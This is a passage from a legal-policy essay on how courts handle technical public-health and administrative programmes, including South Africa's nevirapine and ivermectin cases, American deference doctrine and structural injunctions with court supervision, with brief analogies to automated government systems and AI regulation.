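On safety, Ntsaluba pointed to skin reactions and hepatitis in patients on long-term treatment and argued that nobody could be sure a short course would not cause them too. The Constitutional Court called safety "no more than a hypothetical issue", because there was no evidence that one dose each for mother and baby had harmed anyone (paragraph 60). The World Health Organization recommended this use without qualification. South Africa's specialist medicines regulator, the Medicines Control Council, had registered nevirapine in 1998 and approved its use at birth in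 April 2001. By law, it could register a drug only after finding it safe, effective and of good quality (paragraphs 12 and 61).

The government's own conduct also weakened its argument. It was already giving nevirapine to women at the pilot sites, and the judges called it "unthinkable" that officials would gamble with the lives of thousands of mothers and babies by giving them an unsafe drug (paragraph 62). The drug would be no more dangerous in public hospitals outside the pilot programme.

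The last reason was a shortage of counsellors, space and money, which even the pilot sites were struggling with. The Court accepted the shortage as a reason for not offering the full package everywhere, but found it irrelevant to hospitals that already had testing and counselling (paragraph 66). Surveys showed that all fixed clinics in Gauteng and the Western Cape offered HIV testing, compared with under 15 percent in the Northern Province (paragraph 90). Counsellors at other sites had not been trained to use nevirapine, but the government's manual allowed only 15 hours for the whole training course, and experienced counsellors would need less (paragraph 83).

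The judges needed little medical knowledge, except to weigh the risk of resistance. They compared officials' claims with the officials' own data, manual and conduct, and relied on the council's judgment that the drug was safe. They left the choice of patients to the attending doctor, in consultation with the hospital's medical superintendent. Ntsaluba had objected that public hospitals would face chaos if doctors could prescribe whatever they liked, including expensive heart drugs. This was a fair general point, but nevirapine was free and the government itself had selected it.

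The case was also easier than many technical disputes because the politics were unusual. President Thabo Mbeki had publicly questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and the Court remarked on the political and ideological conflict surrounding the disease (paragraph 20). Neither the health minister nor any of her provincial counterparts gave evidence, although the dispute was about their policy (paragraph 7). A government that had argued the science more carefully could have been much harder to overrule.

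### A court against caution

In *Treatment Action Campaign*, the Constitutional Court of South Africa made a technology available to more people while officials asked for time to study it. In paragraph 131 of the judgment, the judges acknowledged that a powerful and little-known drug called for caution, but thought it more urgent to prevent deaths in the meantime. This is the opposite of the role people often imagine for a court in debates about AI, which is to restrain a company or agency that wants to move too fast.

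The court accepted that the pilot sites were useful for learning how to train staff and whether mothers would use formula milk safely. The government's mistake was to treat the need for research as a reason to withhold the drug from everyone else (paragraphs 67 and 68). A health department that limits an AI diagnostic tool to a few hospitals could face the same complaint from patients elsewhere. To win on similar grounds, those patients would need something comparable to the Medicines Control Council's approval, and many AI systems have never gone through such a process.

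The Court also held that a public health programme cannot be reasonable unless the government makes its contents known, including to district nurses and patients (paragraph 123). Only three of the nine provinces had publicly announced a plan to expand access to nevirapine. The publicity requirement adds to the criteria from *Grootboom*, and a judge can apply it without understanding the medicine.

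The judges declined to define a minimum core or to decide how to spend public money most effectively, conceding that courts are not equipped for the broad factual and political inquiries this would require (paragraph 37). They also declined to decide whether preventing infections would save the state money. The economist Nicoli Nattrass had calculated that the state would save R179 per pregnancy if mothers took nevirapine and breastfed, and R341 if they used formula milk instead, because fewer children would need treatment. The government answered that it still had to find the money in the short term. By the time of the appeal it had raised its annual HIV budget from R350 million to R1 billion, so the Court saw no need to settle the argument (paragraphs 116 to 120).

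The Court also did not order free formula milk for every mother who wanted it, although the High Court had included formula in the programme it ordered. Formula prevents infection through breast milk, but it can be dangerous for families without clean water. The judges thought the evidence was insufficient and left the subject to health workers and further research (paragraph 128). They ordered the government to lift its restriction on nevirapine but left it free to adopt an equally good or better method later.

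### Ivermectin and the vaccine

During the Covid-19 pandemic, South African courts faced similar demands for ivermectin, a drug used to treat parasites. The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority, which had replaced the council, found no reliable research showing that it worked against Covid. People were buying illicit supplies, so the regulator started a programme of "controlled compassionate use", according to the news service Medical Brief. It approved five importers and let health facilities keep stocks, but doctors still had to apply for each patient. An early court order in 2021 let doctors begin urgent treatment before the regulator approved the application.

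According to Plasket (2022) in *South African Health Products Regulatory Authority v African Christian Democratic Party*, the party asked the High Court to go further and remove the restrictions "until such time as clinical evidence demonstrates Ivermectin to not be effective". Medicines regulators normally expect a manufacturer to show that a drug works before they approve it. The party's request would have reversed this burden by letting patients take ivermectin until somebody proved it ineffective.

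No court ruled on the medical evidence, because the party and three other groups of applicants settled with the regulator and the health minister in 2021. The settlement largely followed the regulator's own programme. But the George Herald's *ACDP says ivermectin court order is victory* (2021) reports that the party called the settlement a victory, because pharmacists and doctors could also make up ivermectin for patients without applying to the regulator.

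Judge Cassim Sardiwalla made the settlement a court order and added a requirement that the regulator report every three months on changes to the programme, newly approved products and importers, the amount supplied and the places allowed to stock it. The regulator and the minister had objected. He promised them a hearing, then cancelled it on the morning it was due and issued the order the same day.

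The evidence for ivermectin weakened soon afterwards. In July 2021 a website for early research withdrew an Egyptian study that had reported a dramatic fall in deaths, after critics found serious problems with its data. *Effect of Early Treatment with Ivermectin among Patients with Covid-19* (Reis and colleagues, 2022) then reported a trial in Brazil with 679 patients in each group. About 14.7 percent of patients on ivermectin went to hospital or needed a long stay in an emergency unit, compared with 16.3 percent on placebo, not a clear difference. The regulator stopped its programme in May 2022 because it had found no credible evidence of a benefit, according to GroundUp's *Supreme Court of Appeal reverses controversial ivermectin ruling*.

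In November 2022 the Supreme Court of Appeal removed the reporting duty. Writing for a unanimous court, Plasket gave three reasons: Sardiwalla had not heard the parties, none of them had applied for supervision, and there was no evidence that the regulator needed it. A settlement suggested that the parties were cooperating. The appeal judges did not consider whether ivermectin worked, since they could decide the appeal without doing so.

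The nevirapine and ivermectin claimants both argued that doctors should be free to use a promising drug in an emergency. But the specialist regulator had approved nevirapine for the use the claimants wanted, while it had found no reliable support for ivermectin as a treatment for Covid. That would have given a judge good grounds for treating the two requests differently before the Brazilian trial's results came out. A regulator can be wrong, so its opinion cannot settle every case, but someone who asks a court to override the regulator should have to explain what it overlooked.

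India's Supreme Court handled a policy on medicines differently in 2021, during a severe wave of Covid. It took up the matter on its own initiative, in *In Re: Distribution of Essential Supplies and Services During Pandemic*. From 1 May, the central government bought half of the country's vaccine supply and vaccinated people aged 45 and over free of charge. State governments and private hospitals had to buy the other half for younger adults. Covishield, the most widely used vaccine, cost the central government 150 rupees a dose, the states 300 and private hospitals 600.

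The government warned the judges that overzealous intervention, however well meant, could have unforeseen consequences. It said it had relied on expert advice and needed room to act in a crisis. In an order dated 31 May, the judges agreed that they should not choose between two effective policies. But their preliminary view was that the decision to charge for younger adults' vaccinations, after providing free ones to older groups, was "arbitrary and irrational".

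The judges then asked questions that they could pose without knowing how a vaccine works. They asked why the central government did not use its bargaining power to buy vaccines for everyone, and how it had spent the 350 billion rupees in its vaccine budget. They requested purchase dates, delivery forecasts and the internal documents that recorded officials' reasoning. They also questioned a rule that made younger adults register through an online portal, because many poor and rural people had no reliable internet access.

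On 7 June Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that the central government would buy 75 percent of vaccine supplies and give them to the states, so that all adults could get free vaccinations at public centres from 21 June. He attributed the change to the states' difficulties and their requests for central purchasing. Several state governments had been asking for this, so it is unclear how much the Court's order contributed. The Court never made a final ruling that the earlier policy was unlawful. It asked officials to explain a strange pricing system, which avoided the risk of designing a replacement but did not guarantee any change.

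### How much weight to give an expert

Two years after *Treatment Action Campaign*, the Constitutional Court of South Africa explained deference in *Bato Star*, a case about fishing quotas. An official had divided the annual hake catch among companies that together had asked for nearly ten times that amount. The law required him to consider conservation, economic growth and the need to open the industry to people apartheid had excluded. He took 5 percent of the existing companies' allocations and redistributed it, partly according to how far each company had changed its ownership and workforce. Bato Star, which had asked for more than twelve times its previous quota, argued that he had done too little for newcomers.

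The company relied partly on the unreasonableness ground in the 2000 administrative justice statute. Read literally, that ground would invalidate hardly any decisions, but Justice O'Regan gave it a more demanding meaning because the Constitution requires administrative action to be reasonable. A court can intervene if a reasonable decision-maker could not have reached the decision (paragraph 44). How closely the court examines the decision depends on, among other things, the official's expertise, the reasons he gave, the competing interests and the effect on people's lives (paragraph 45).

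O'Regan wrote that judges owe officials respect because of the separation of powers, not as a courtesy (paragraph 46). Judges should give due weight to findings of fact and policy decisions by people with special experience, particularly when they must balance several goals. A court can still intervene if the decision will not reasonably achieve its goal, lacks reasonable support in the facts or does not make sense in light of the reasons given. It should not "rubber-stamp an unreasonable decision" merely because the subject is complicated or because of who decided (paragraph 48). Bato Star lost because the official had considered the relevant goals and could explain his choice. The Court did not ask whether 25 or 50 percent would have been better.

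American courts use similar ideas, and two Supreme Court judgments from June 1983 show how much their approach can vary. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* concerned a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. The road safety agency had estimated that the rule would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but cancelled it in 1981, before it took effect. Manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in almost every car, and passengers could permanently detach most of these belts, so the agency was no longer sure that the rule would save many lives.

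The justices unanimously held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Five of the nine also faulted its reasoning about belts. An ordinary belt must be fastened on every trip, but an automatic belt works until somebody detaches it, so passengers who did nothing would now be protected. The agency could not justify its decision merely by mentioning "substantial uncertainty", but had to explain why the evidence was too uncertain to support the rule. The Court sent the matter back for a new decision rather than ordering the agency to require airbags, and the agency issued a new rule in 1984.

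In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided 18 days earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court considered how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accounted for radioactive waste when it licensed power stations. The commission assumed that permanent storage would release no radioactive material, because its staff believed engineers would develop a way to isolate the waste. An environmental group argued that this "zero release" assumption ignored serious uncertainty. A lower court agreed, but the Supreme Court upheld the commission's rule.

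Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the commission had acknowledged the uncertainties, used the assumption for a limited purpose and made cautious estimates elsewhere. She also wrote that it was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court should generally be at its most deferential. Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, connects this passage with the idea that agencies are better equipped than courts to decide scientific matters. She distinguishes this scientific expertise from an agency's knowledge of what a statute means and from its authority to make policy, though judges often mix these together. In *Loper Bright*, later in 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, but it did not end deference on technical facts.

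The two 1983 judgments are compatible because the nuclear commission had confronted the uncertainty and explained its assumption, while the road safety agency had overlooked an obvious option. Even so, an official may use the language of *Baltimore Gas* to present a decision about how much risk the public should bear as a scientific prediction, and a judge may stop asking questions on hearing that the prediction is at the "frontier" of science. Scientists can estimate the chance that a storage site will leak, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance is acceptable.

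AI decisions can fall on either side of this line. If a welfare agency claims that its software rarely makes mistakes, a judge can compare the claim with the agency's records and examine the agency's reasons as closely as the Supreme Court did in *State Farm*. A regulator who predicts whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon is in a position more like the nuclear commission's. A court should probably give that prediction considerable weight if the regulator discloses the test results and explains what remains uncertain. The judge has less reason to trust the same prediction from the model's developer, because the company makes money from the release, even though it may know more than the regulator.

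## Structural injunctions: how much an order prescribes and who checks it

After finding a programme unreasonable, a judge may declare the breach and leave officials to fix it, as the Constitutional Court did at the end of *Grootboom*. If she doubts that a declaration will be enough, she can make a structural injunction. She usually also keeps supervisory jurisdiction, which means the case stays open so that she can check whether officials carry out the order.

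American federal courts developed this kind of order to desegregate schools. In 1954 the U.S. Supreme Court held that racially separate public schools were unconstitutional. A year later, in *Brown II*, it sent the cases back to local federal judges, who were to require "a prompt and reasonable start" and decide whether each school board's plan was adequate. The boards would work out the details of buildings, buses, staff and attendance zones. The justices set no deadline, saying only that desegregation should proceed "with all deliberate speed". Ten years after the 1954 judgment, only about 1 percent of Black children in the states of the former Confederacy went to school with white children.

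Judges later issued much more specific orders. In Charlotte, North Carolina, Judge James McMillan rejected the school board's plans and appointed an education expert, John Finger, to write one. The board's last proposal would have left more than half of Black elementary pupils in schools that were at least 86 percent Black. Finger grouped inner-city schools with suburban ones and bused children between them. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result in *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg* (1971), and federal judges then used similar orders for prisons and mental hospitals.

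In *Treatment Action Campaign*, the Constitutional Court of South Africa cited both American judgments when it considered what it could order (paragraph 107). It had already said in 1998 that a court could order a city council to end unfair treatment and report back. In 1999 it had ordered the Electoral Commission to let prisoners vote and to submit a detailed plan for public scrutiny.

### The working cycle

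Supervised orders usually follow the same cycle, although courts skip some steps and repeat others:

1. The court finds a breach and identifies the duty that the defendant has failed to meet.
2. It orders the defendant to produce a plan by a certain date.
3. The defendant files the plan, and later its progress reports, on affidavit, which means that a named official swears that they are true.
4. The claimants comment, and sometimes independent experts do too.
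5. The court approves the plan or sends it back for changes.
6. The parties return to court if the defendant misses a target or circumstances change. Supervision ends when the court is satisfied that the defendant has complied.

Under this arrangement, officials who know the organisation write the first draft, and the people it has harmed look for omissions. The judge examines a concrete proposal, which is easier than inventing one. The oath discourages officials from exaggerating their progress, because lying in an affidavit is a crime. But each round can take months, and the judge depends heavily on what the defendant chooses to tell her.

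### What counts as dictating the design

A common complaint about structural injunctions is that they let judges run programmes. Whether this is fair depends on how much the order prescribes. The following orders are all real, and they run from the least prescriptive to the most:

1. Declare a breach. In *Eldridge v British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the province had to make sign-language interpreters available to deaf patients who needed them. It made only a declaration, because the government had "myriad options" for correcting the fault.
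2. Require reasons or disclosure. In November 2026 South Africa's Land Court ordered the land reform department to list the claims about which it had never properly notified the landowners, according to Broughton (2026), in *Land Court keeps lost labour tenant claims alive*.
3. Require consultation. In the *Olivia Road* case, the Constitutional Court told Johannesburg to negotiate with people it wanted to evict.
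4. Require a plan. In the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Adonisi and Others v Minister for Transport and Public Works, Western Cape* (2026), the judges ordered Cape Town and its province to report their plans for affordable housing.
5. Set a result to be reached. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that California reduce its prison population to 137.5 percent of the prisons' design capacity.
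6. Remove a faulty part. In *Treatment Action Campaign*, the Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift its restriction on nevirapine.
7. Specify the replacement. In 1993 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of the criminal law on abortion and wrote detailed interim rules, which applied until parliament passed a new law.

An order to disclose can be fairly demanding even though it does not prescribe policy. The Land Court made its order because the department had lost claims and failed for decades to notify landowners. Almost 5,500 claims were already known to need a first or a fresh notice, and there may be many more. The court needed to find out how many cases there were, and it did not decide in advance what to do with those listed.

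The housing order goes further because it requires Cape Town and the province to commit to projects that others can criticise. Broughton (2026), in *Huge court victory in battle for affordable housing in Cape Town*, reports that the case began with the sale of a former school site to a private school. The city pointed to planned housing projects, but several had stalled for over a decade. Justice Nonkosi Mhlantla wrote that "paper plans do not amount to constitutional compliance." The Court gave the authorities three months to report to the High Court on their policies and projects, but it did not choose the sites or set the number of homes.

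Suppose a benefits agency's fraud software wrongly stops people's payments. A judge could declare the practice unlawful, order the agency to publish its error figures, or make it consult claimants and submit a plan. She could also require it to restore every wrongly stopped payment within ten days, or forbid it to stop a payment based on the software's score alone. She could issue any of these orders without knowing how to build the software, and would need that knowledge only if she chose the replacement model or set the score at which it should flag a claim.

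The ranking measures how much choice the defendant loses, not how much the order costs. A state that must empty thousands of prison beds may spend far more than a hospital that must adopt one particular form. The ranking also doesn't show who will check compliance. The nevirapine order was fairly specific but required no reports to the court, whereas the Cape Town order prescribes less but does require reports.

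### Talking before evicting

Johannesburg wanted to remove more than 400 people from two inner-city buildings it considered unsafe. The Constitutional Court heard the occupiers' appeal in August 2007. Two days later, before deciding whether the eviction was lawful, it ordered the city and the occupiers to "engage with each other meaningfully" and report the results on affidavit by early October. They had to discuss the wider dispute and ways to make the buildings safer in the meantime.

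The city and the occupiers reached an agreement by the end of October. The city would supply water, toilets, refuse collection and fire extinguishers, and then move the occupiers to other buildings at rents they could afford. The Court approved the agreement in November. In his judgment the following February, Yacoob wrote that a city should normally talk to occupiers before it sues, and keep a record of the talks. A city that refuses to talk without good reason may fail to get its eviction order.

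The occupiers could explain what they earned and where they needed to live, which a building inspector could not have told the judges. But the Court did not rule on the city's housing plan for everyone else living in unsafe buildings, so the solution covered only those who had gone to court.

Later cases added substance to the requirement. Fowkes, in *Latest Developments in the South African Court's Most Expansive Socio-Economic Rights Doctrine*, describes how the judges came to emphasise alternative accommodation and to postpone evictions until local authorities provided it. In *De Wet*, they held that a judge must decide for herself whether an eviction is fair, even if the occupiers appear to have consented. If she is unsure of the facts, she must investigate before making an order.

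Many supporters of social rights think the approach gives poor people a discussion when they need a definite right to alternative housing. Property owners complain about the delay. The owner in *De Wet* had put his pension into the building, and by the time of the Constitutional Court hearing he depended on lawyers who worked for free. Fowkes is sympathetic to the Court's approach and thinks its costs might fall as lower courts learn to use it. But he criticises everyone involved for not asking whether the money spent on engagement and litigation would do more good if investors and the state spent it on housing.

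### The nevirapine order, clause by clause

In *Treatment Action Campaign*, the government's lawyers argued that the Constitutional Court of South Africa could only declare the policy unconstitutional, leaving officials to decide how to respond. The Court rejected this, pointing out that a declaration can also change policy and cost money (paragraph 99). If a court's finding intrudes on the executive's work, it wrote, that is "an intrusion mandated by the Constitution itself".

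Clause 1 of the order (paragraph 135) replaces the High Court's order, and clauses 5 and 6 deal with costs and late evidence. Clause 2 declares that the government had to devise and carry out, within its available resources, a comprehensive and coordinated programme to reduce mother-to-child transmission of HIV, including reasonable measures for testing, counselling and treatment. It also declares the existing policy deficient because it restricted nevirapine and did not provide for counsellors outside the pilot sites to learn about the drug.

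Clause 3 contains four commands, which the government had to carry out "without delay":

- (a) remove the restrictions that kept nevirapine out of public hospitals and clinics beyond the pilot sites
- (b) permit and facilitate its use there, and make it available when the attending doctor, in consultation with the medical superintendent, thinks a patient should have it
- (c) provide training for counsellors at those hospitals and clinics, if necessary
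- (d) take reasonable measures to extend testing and counselling throughout the public health sector

These commands vary in how easy they are to enforce. A doctor would know at once whether the restriction had been lifted. Whether a province had "facilitated" the drug's use is more debatable, since it might allow prescriptions but fail to stock the pharmacy. The command to extend testing repeats the constitutional standard of reasonable measures and sets no number or date. A province that opened a few testing centres a year could therefore argue that it was complying, and a judge would find it hard to punish the province for contempt.

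Clause 4 let the government adapt its policy without asking permission if "equally appropriate or better methods" became available. The judges had written that policy should be flexible and that court orders should not prevent legitimate changes (paragraph 114). If officials replaced nevirapine with a worse drug, the claimants would have to return to court and prove that it was worse. This arrangement suits medicine and would suit software, where a method that a judge named in an order might be out of date before the appeal.

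The High Court had also ordered the government to revise its policy and submit it for approval. The Constitutional Court removed that requirement, although it accepted that courts have the power to supervise (paragraph 104). It saw no need for supervision in this case because "the government has always respected and executed orders of this Court" (paragraph 129). It considered supervision appropriate only when necessary to secure compliance, for example after officials had ignored an earlier ruling.

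This treats supervision mainly as a response to disobedience. A government willing to comply may still lack the staff or money to do so. Regular reports would have shown whether the provinces with the fewest testing clinics were catching up, and the court could have required such reports without prescribing anything about medicine.

The judges surveyed foreign law and noted that Canadian courts were wary of supervision. Their examples included a Nova Scotia Court of Appeal decision that refused supervision because Canadian governments had no history of defying such rulings. A year later, the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision by five votes to four and upheld the trial judge's order that the province use its best efforts to provide French-language schools and report to him on its progress.

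### A panel for the welfare payments

Judges who order reports may be unable to assess their quality, so some appoint experts to read them. South Africa's Constitutional Court did this in *Black Sash*, a case about the payment of welfare grants.

The South African Social Security Agency had given the job of paying social grants to a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, through an unlawful tender. Ending the contract at once would have stopped the grants, so the Court declared it invalid but suspended the ruling until 31 March 2017 to let the agency find a replacement. In November 2015 the agency told the Court that it would make the payments itself. By April 2016 it knew that it could not, yet it didn't tell the Court until 28 February 2017, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *South African Social Security Agency and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2018).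 The Black Sash Trust, a human rights organisation, had meanwhile brought its own application.

On 17 March 2017, the Court extended the contract for a year on the same terms. It declared that both the agency and Cash Paymaster had a constitutional duty to ensure that people received their grants. A company that takes over a public function can therefore come under duties it would not otherwise have. The Court also required the contract to protect recipients' personal data and prevent anyone from inviting them to share it for marketing. Cash Paymaster had to file an audited statement of its profit, and the agency was to have independent auditors verify it.

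The minister and the agency had to report on affidavit every three months. They had to describe each step they had taken and would take, give dates, and explain any delay. The Court chose a panel of lawyers and technical experts from names the parties submitted, and the Auditor-General, who audits public bodies, joined them. The panel had to evaluate the payments, the search for a new contractor and the agency's preparations to do the work itself. It reported to the Court with recommendations, but could not pay a grant or appoint a contractor.

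The panel soon found shortcomings in the agency's reports and complained that the agency was not giving it information. In November 2017 the Court responded with much more detailed directions. The agency had to send the panel indexed electronic copies of documents by the panel's deadlines, or explain within three working days why it could not. It had to report monthly, file a plan with "precise timelines, dependencies, desired outcomes and risk-mitigation measures", and prepare a contingency plan in case the transfer failed.

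In February 2018 the agency asked for another six months. The Post Office, its intended replacement for Cash Paymaster, could not pay grants in cash. The agency had discovered this in September but did not advertise for another contractor until late January. At the hearing on 6 March, its lawyer said there was no contingency plan, but three days later the agency filed a report that contained one.

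The Constitutional Court of South Africa called the agency's explanation "neither candid nor complete" and inferred that the agency had wanted to force the court to grant the extension. The court granted it anyway, because about 2.8 million people could otherwise have gone without their grants. It also changed the panel's reports to monthly and made the agency pay the costs.

The panel had told the judges about the trouble months before the deadline, but the judges still could not refuse the extension without hurting the people they were trying to protect. A court would face the same difficulty with any automated system that an agency had made indispensable. It could fine the agency or order it to prepare an alternative, but nobody would believe a threat to switch the system off.

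The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Black Sash Trust (Freedom Under Law Intervening) v Minister of Social Development* (2018) held the former minister, Bathabile Dlamini, personally liable for costs because of her gross negligence. Cash Paymaster stopped paying grants that September, but the dispute over its profits continued. The Court's *Freedom Under Law v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2021) gave accountants ten days to list the documents still missing from the audit that the Court had ordered four years earlier.

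### A special master for the land claims

In *Mwelase*, the courts appointed someone with a larger role. Under apartheid, labour tenants worked on farms in return for the use of land instead of wages. A 1996 law allowed them to claim ownership, and 20,524 applied by the 2001 deadline. The land reform department left thousands of claims unprocessed.

The Land Claims Court decided to appoint a special master to help it supervise the department. The Supreme Court of Appeal thought this went too far and reversed the decision, but the Constitutional Court restored it in 2019. Justice Edwin Cameron wrote for the majority that the department had failed for years and that the special master would assist the court in its own task of making the department obey the law.

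The special master, Professor Richard Levin, had to work with the department on a plan that counted the outstanding claims, estimated the staff and money they required, and set yearly targets. The Land Claims Court approved the plan in 2020. He also redesigned how officials investigate a claim. The Special Master of Labour Tenants told Parliament in 2023 that researchers would record the family's life history, look on the farm for physical evidence such as ancestral graves and the remains of homesteads, and then assemble a file for mediation, arbitration or trial. The judge, who might not have thought of looking for graves, did not have to design the investigations herself.

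The results so far are poor. More than 9,000 claims were unfinished in 2020, and 8,913 remained in August 2026, according to Parliament of South Africa (2026). The department had referred 302 cases to the Land Court, which replaced the Land Claims Court in 2024, and judges were actively managing 199 of them. But the "War Room" meant to coordinate the work was not fully operating, and there was too little money for lawyers and expert witnesses. Nyhontso reported in *Land Reform and rural Development Dept Budget Vote 2026/27* that the department had finalised 61 labour tenant matters with the special master's support, and if that was a year's work, the remaining claims would take almost 150 years.

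The count of outstanding claims may understate what the special master has achieved, because much of his work has been finding records and preparing cases. A representative of the Association for Rural Advancement, which brought the case with the claimants, told the Mail & Guardian that processing had sped up over two financial years and that "we now have the data to monitor the situation". The Land Court's order of November 2026 suggests that the data are still incomplete.

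Supervision continues, and the Land Court's *Minutes of the meeting regarding the Special Masters Progress Report* (2026) concern a meeting held on 4 August. The parties have also argued about who should evaluate the programme. Mukurukuru Media's *Labour tenants’ long wait continues as court reserves judgment* reports that the association wanted the special master's office to lead the evaluation, with an independent steering committee, while the department preferred a retired judge or a consultant. The special master knows the programme best, but he would be assessing work that he supervises and partly designed, so a court that relies on an outside expert may eventually need someone else to evaluate that expert's work.

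Judges in the United States often rely on monitors to oversee consent decrees, which are settlements that a court adopts as enforceable orders. A monitor typically inspects records, interviews staff and reports on whether the defendant has met each requirement. Judges in competition cases have used technical committees for similar work.

Los Angeles accepted a decree for its police in 2001, after a corruption scandal. The monitor, a private firm, reported to the judge every quarter. The decree required a computer system to flag officers with worrying records of force or complaints. The department took years longer than planned to build it, which was partly why the judge extended the decree in 2006. He ended most of the supervision in 2009. Researchers at Harvard found that year that public confidence in the police had risen and that officers used serious force less often, though a new police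 chief had made changes of his own. Oakland's police accepted a monitor in 2003 under a settlement meant to last about five years, and they were still under supervision two decades later.

### When officials ignore a broad order

*Hutto v. Finney* (1978) shows how a judge can end up prescribing the details of an institution's daily life. Arkansas prisoners began a series of lawsuits in the 1960s. Guards kept an average of four men, and sometimes ten or more, in each windowless, eight-by-ten-foot punishment cell. The men got fewer than 1,000 calories a day from "grue", a baked paste of meat, potatoes, eggs and other food.

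In 1969 the federal judge told the prison authorities to make a substantial start on improvements and report to him. In 1970 he found the prison system unconstitutional and ordered a plan. By 1973 he thought conditions had improved enough to stop supervising, but an appeals court disagreed. In 1976 he found that conditions had in some respects become worse. This time he limited the number of men in a cell, required a bunk for each, banned grue and set a maximum of 30 days in punitive isolation.

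The state objected to the 30-day limit because the Constitution contains no such number. The Supreme Court upheld the limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that it might have been unnecessary if the authorities had obeyed the earlier orders. A crowded cell and a bad diet might be tolerable for a few days but not for months, so limiting the time was one way to prevent cruelty. Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that the judge had gone beyond correcting the constitutional violation.

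Structural injunctions become more detailed because courts are reluctant to punish contempt of an unclear order. If little changes after a broad order, the judge writes a more specific one, which makes violations easier to identify. After several rounds, a judge who wanted to avoid designing a prison ends up deciding how many beds it has. With a technical system, she might start by requiring reasonable accuracy and finish by setting an error threshold that she doesn't fully understand.

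Defenders of these orders reply that the defendant can prevent escalation by complying. They also point out that the judge can take a specific rule from an expert, a professional standard or the defendant's own policy rather than inventing it. These arguments are good when officials are stubborn, but less convincing when officials are incompetent or short of money, because a more detailed order does not supply the staff they lack.

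A judge can also check a programme more closely without prescribing more of it. In *Black Sash*, the directions of November 2017 required more information, more often, but still let the agency choose how to pay the grants. *Hlophe* followed a similar course after the city of Johannesburg repeatedly failed to house people evicted from private property. *Courts, Capacity and Engagement* (2013) describes Judge Satchwell's complex order, which included questions designed to uncover the causes of the city's general failure. The article praises the order but argues that she should have gone further and used the engagement requirement to create and manage a process for fixing the administrative failures. A court that did this would be prescribing how officials work, even if it left their housing policy alone.

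### Limits on American decrees

American judges and legislators have since made structural injunctions easier to change and end. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a Boston sheriff had inherited a consent decree that promised single cells in a new jail. The number of prisoners grew faster than expected, and he wanted to put two men in some cells. The Supreme Court said that a party asking to modify a decree must show a significant change in the facts or the law, and that the new terms must be suitably tailored to that change. Under clause 4 of the nevirapine order, by contrast, officials could adopt a better method without going back to court.

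*Horne v. Flores* (2009) concerned how Arizona taught children who were still learning English. In 2000, a federal court found that the state's funding for these pupils was arbitrary and inadequate. When the legislature did not comply with later orders, the court imposed fines that eventually exceeded $20 million. The state's schools superintendent and legislative leaders argued that better teaching methods and other reforms had made the old funding order unnecessary.

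The Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that the lower courts had focused too much on funding and too little on whether pupils were now receiving what the law required. Justice Samuel Alito warned that officials sometimes welcome a decree because it helps them get money, and that it can bind their elected successors to policies that voters have rejected. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the lower courts had properly considered the changes and feared that the ruling would make the law harder to enforce. Alito's distinction between an order's goal and the means of reaching it would be useful in a case about software. An agency that had promised to have a person check every decision should be able to propose a more accurate safeguard if it can show that claimants still get correct decisions.

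Congress set stricter rules for prison cases in the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. A judge's order must extend no further than necessary to correct the violation and use the least intrusive means of doing so. After two years, either side can ask the judge to end the order, and the judge must do so unless she finds a current and ongoing violation. When a judge appoints a special master, each side proposes up to five candidates and may strike three from the other's list. The judiciary pays the special master, and the judge must review every six months whether the appointment is still necessary.

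Only a panel of three judges can order a prison to reduce its population. The panel must first find that an earlier, less intrusive order failed and that the officials had a reasonable time to comply with it. The Act therefore requires courts to escalate, starting with milder orders.

California's case met these conditions. One federal court had appointed a special master for mental health care in the state's prisons in 1995, and another had appointed an outside manager, called a receiver, to run the prisons' medical care. Neither appointment brought care up to the constitutional standard. The prisons held about twice as many people as they were built to hold, so the judges set the limit of 137.5 percent and let the state decide whether to build cells, move prisoners elsewhere or release them. The Supreme Court upheld the order five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, called it "perhaps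 the most radical injunction issued by a court in our Nation's history".

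## What happened after the South African judgments

Officials comply with a court order when they do what it says. A judgment's impact is the wider change that follows it, which may be larger or smaller than the order required. A government can comply fully and still leave the claimants almost as badly off as before, or it can change a policy that no court told it to change.

The Constitutional Court's final order in Irene Grootboom's case, made on 4 October 2000, only declared what the housing programme had to include and where it fell short. It did not require anyone to build her a house, so her long wait for one was not disobedience of the order. People often cite her death in a shack in 2008 as proof that the government ignored the Court, but it is evidence about the judgment's impact, and perhaps about the Court's choice of order. Stronger enforcement helps when officials disobey an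 order, but when they obey and little changes, judges have to order something different.

Researchers disagree about why South African orders so often have disappointing results. Langford and Kahanovitz (2010), in *Just Tick the Boxes?*, say this is partly because scholars have interpreted the same orders differently, studied different periods and expected different things from a lawsuit. By their account, Pieterse blames cautious orders, while Mbazira, in a 2008 article on orders that officials had not carried out, blames weak enforcement. Mbazira's article is six pages long, which leaves little room to follow each case over time.

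Langford and Kahanovitz compared housing cases and concluded that officials usually did not comply at first, however strong the order was, but that compliance often improved over several years. They used judgments, interviews, site visits, informal surveys, policy documents and press reports. They chose the cases themselves, so their work cannot show what share of all orders officials obey. Their 2010 text is an early draft of a chapter published in 2017, and it lacks the parts on *Olivia Road* and the nevirapine case. Kahanovitz was one of the lawyers for the organisations that intervened in *Grootboom*, according to New Frame's *Irene Grootboom’s unbuilt house* (2020).

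### Toilets and taps on the sports field

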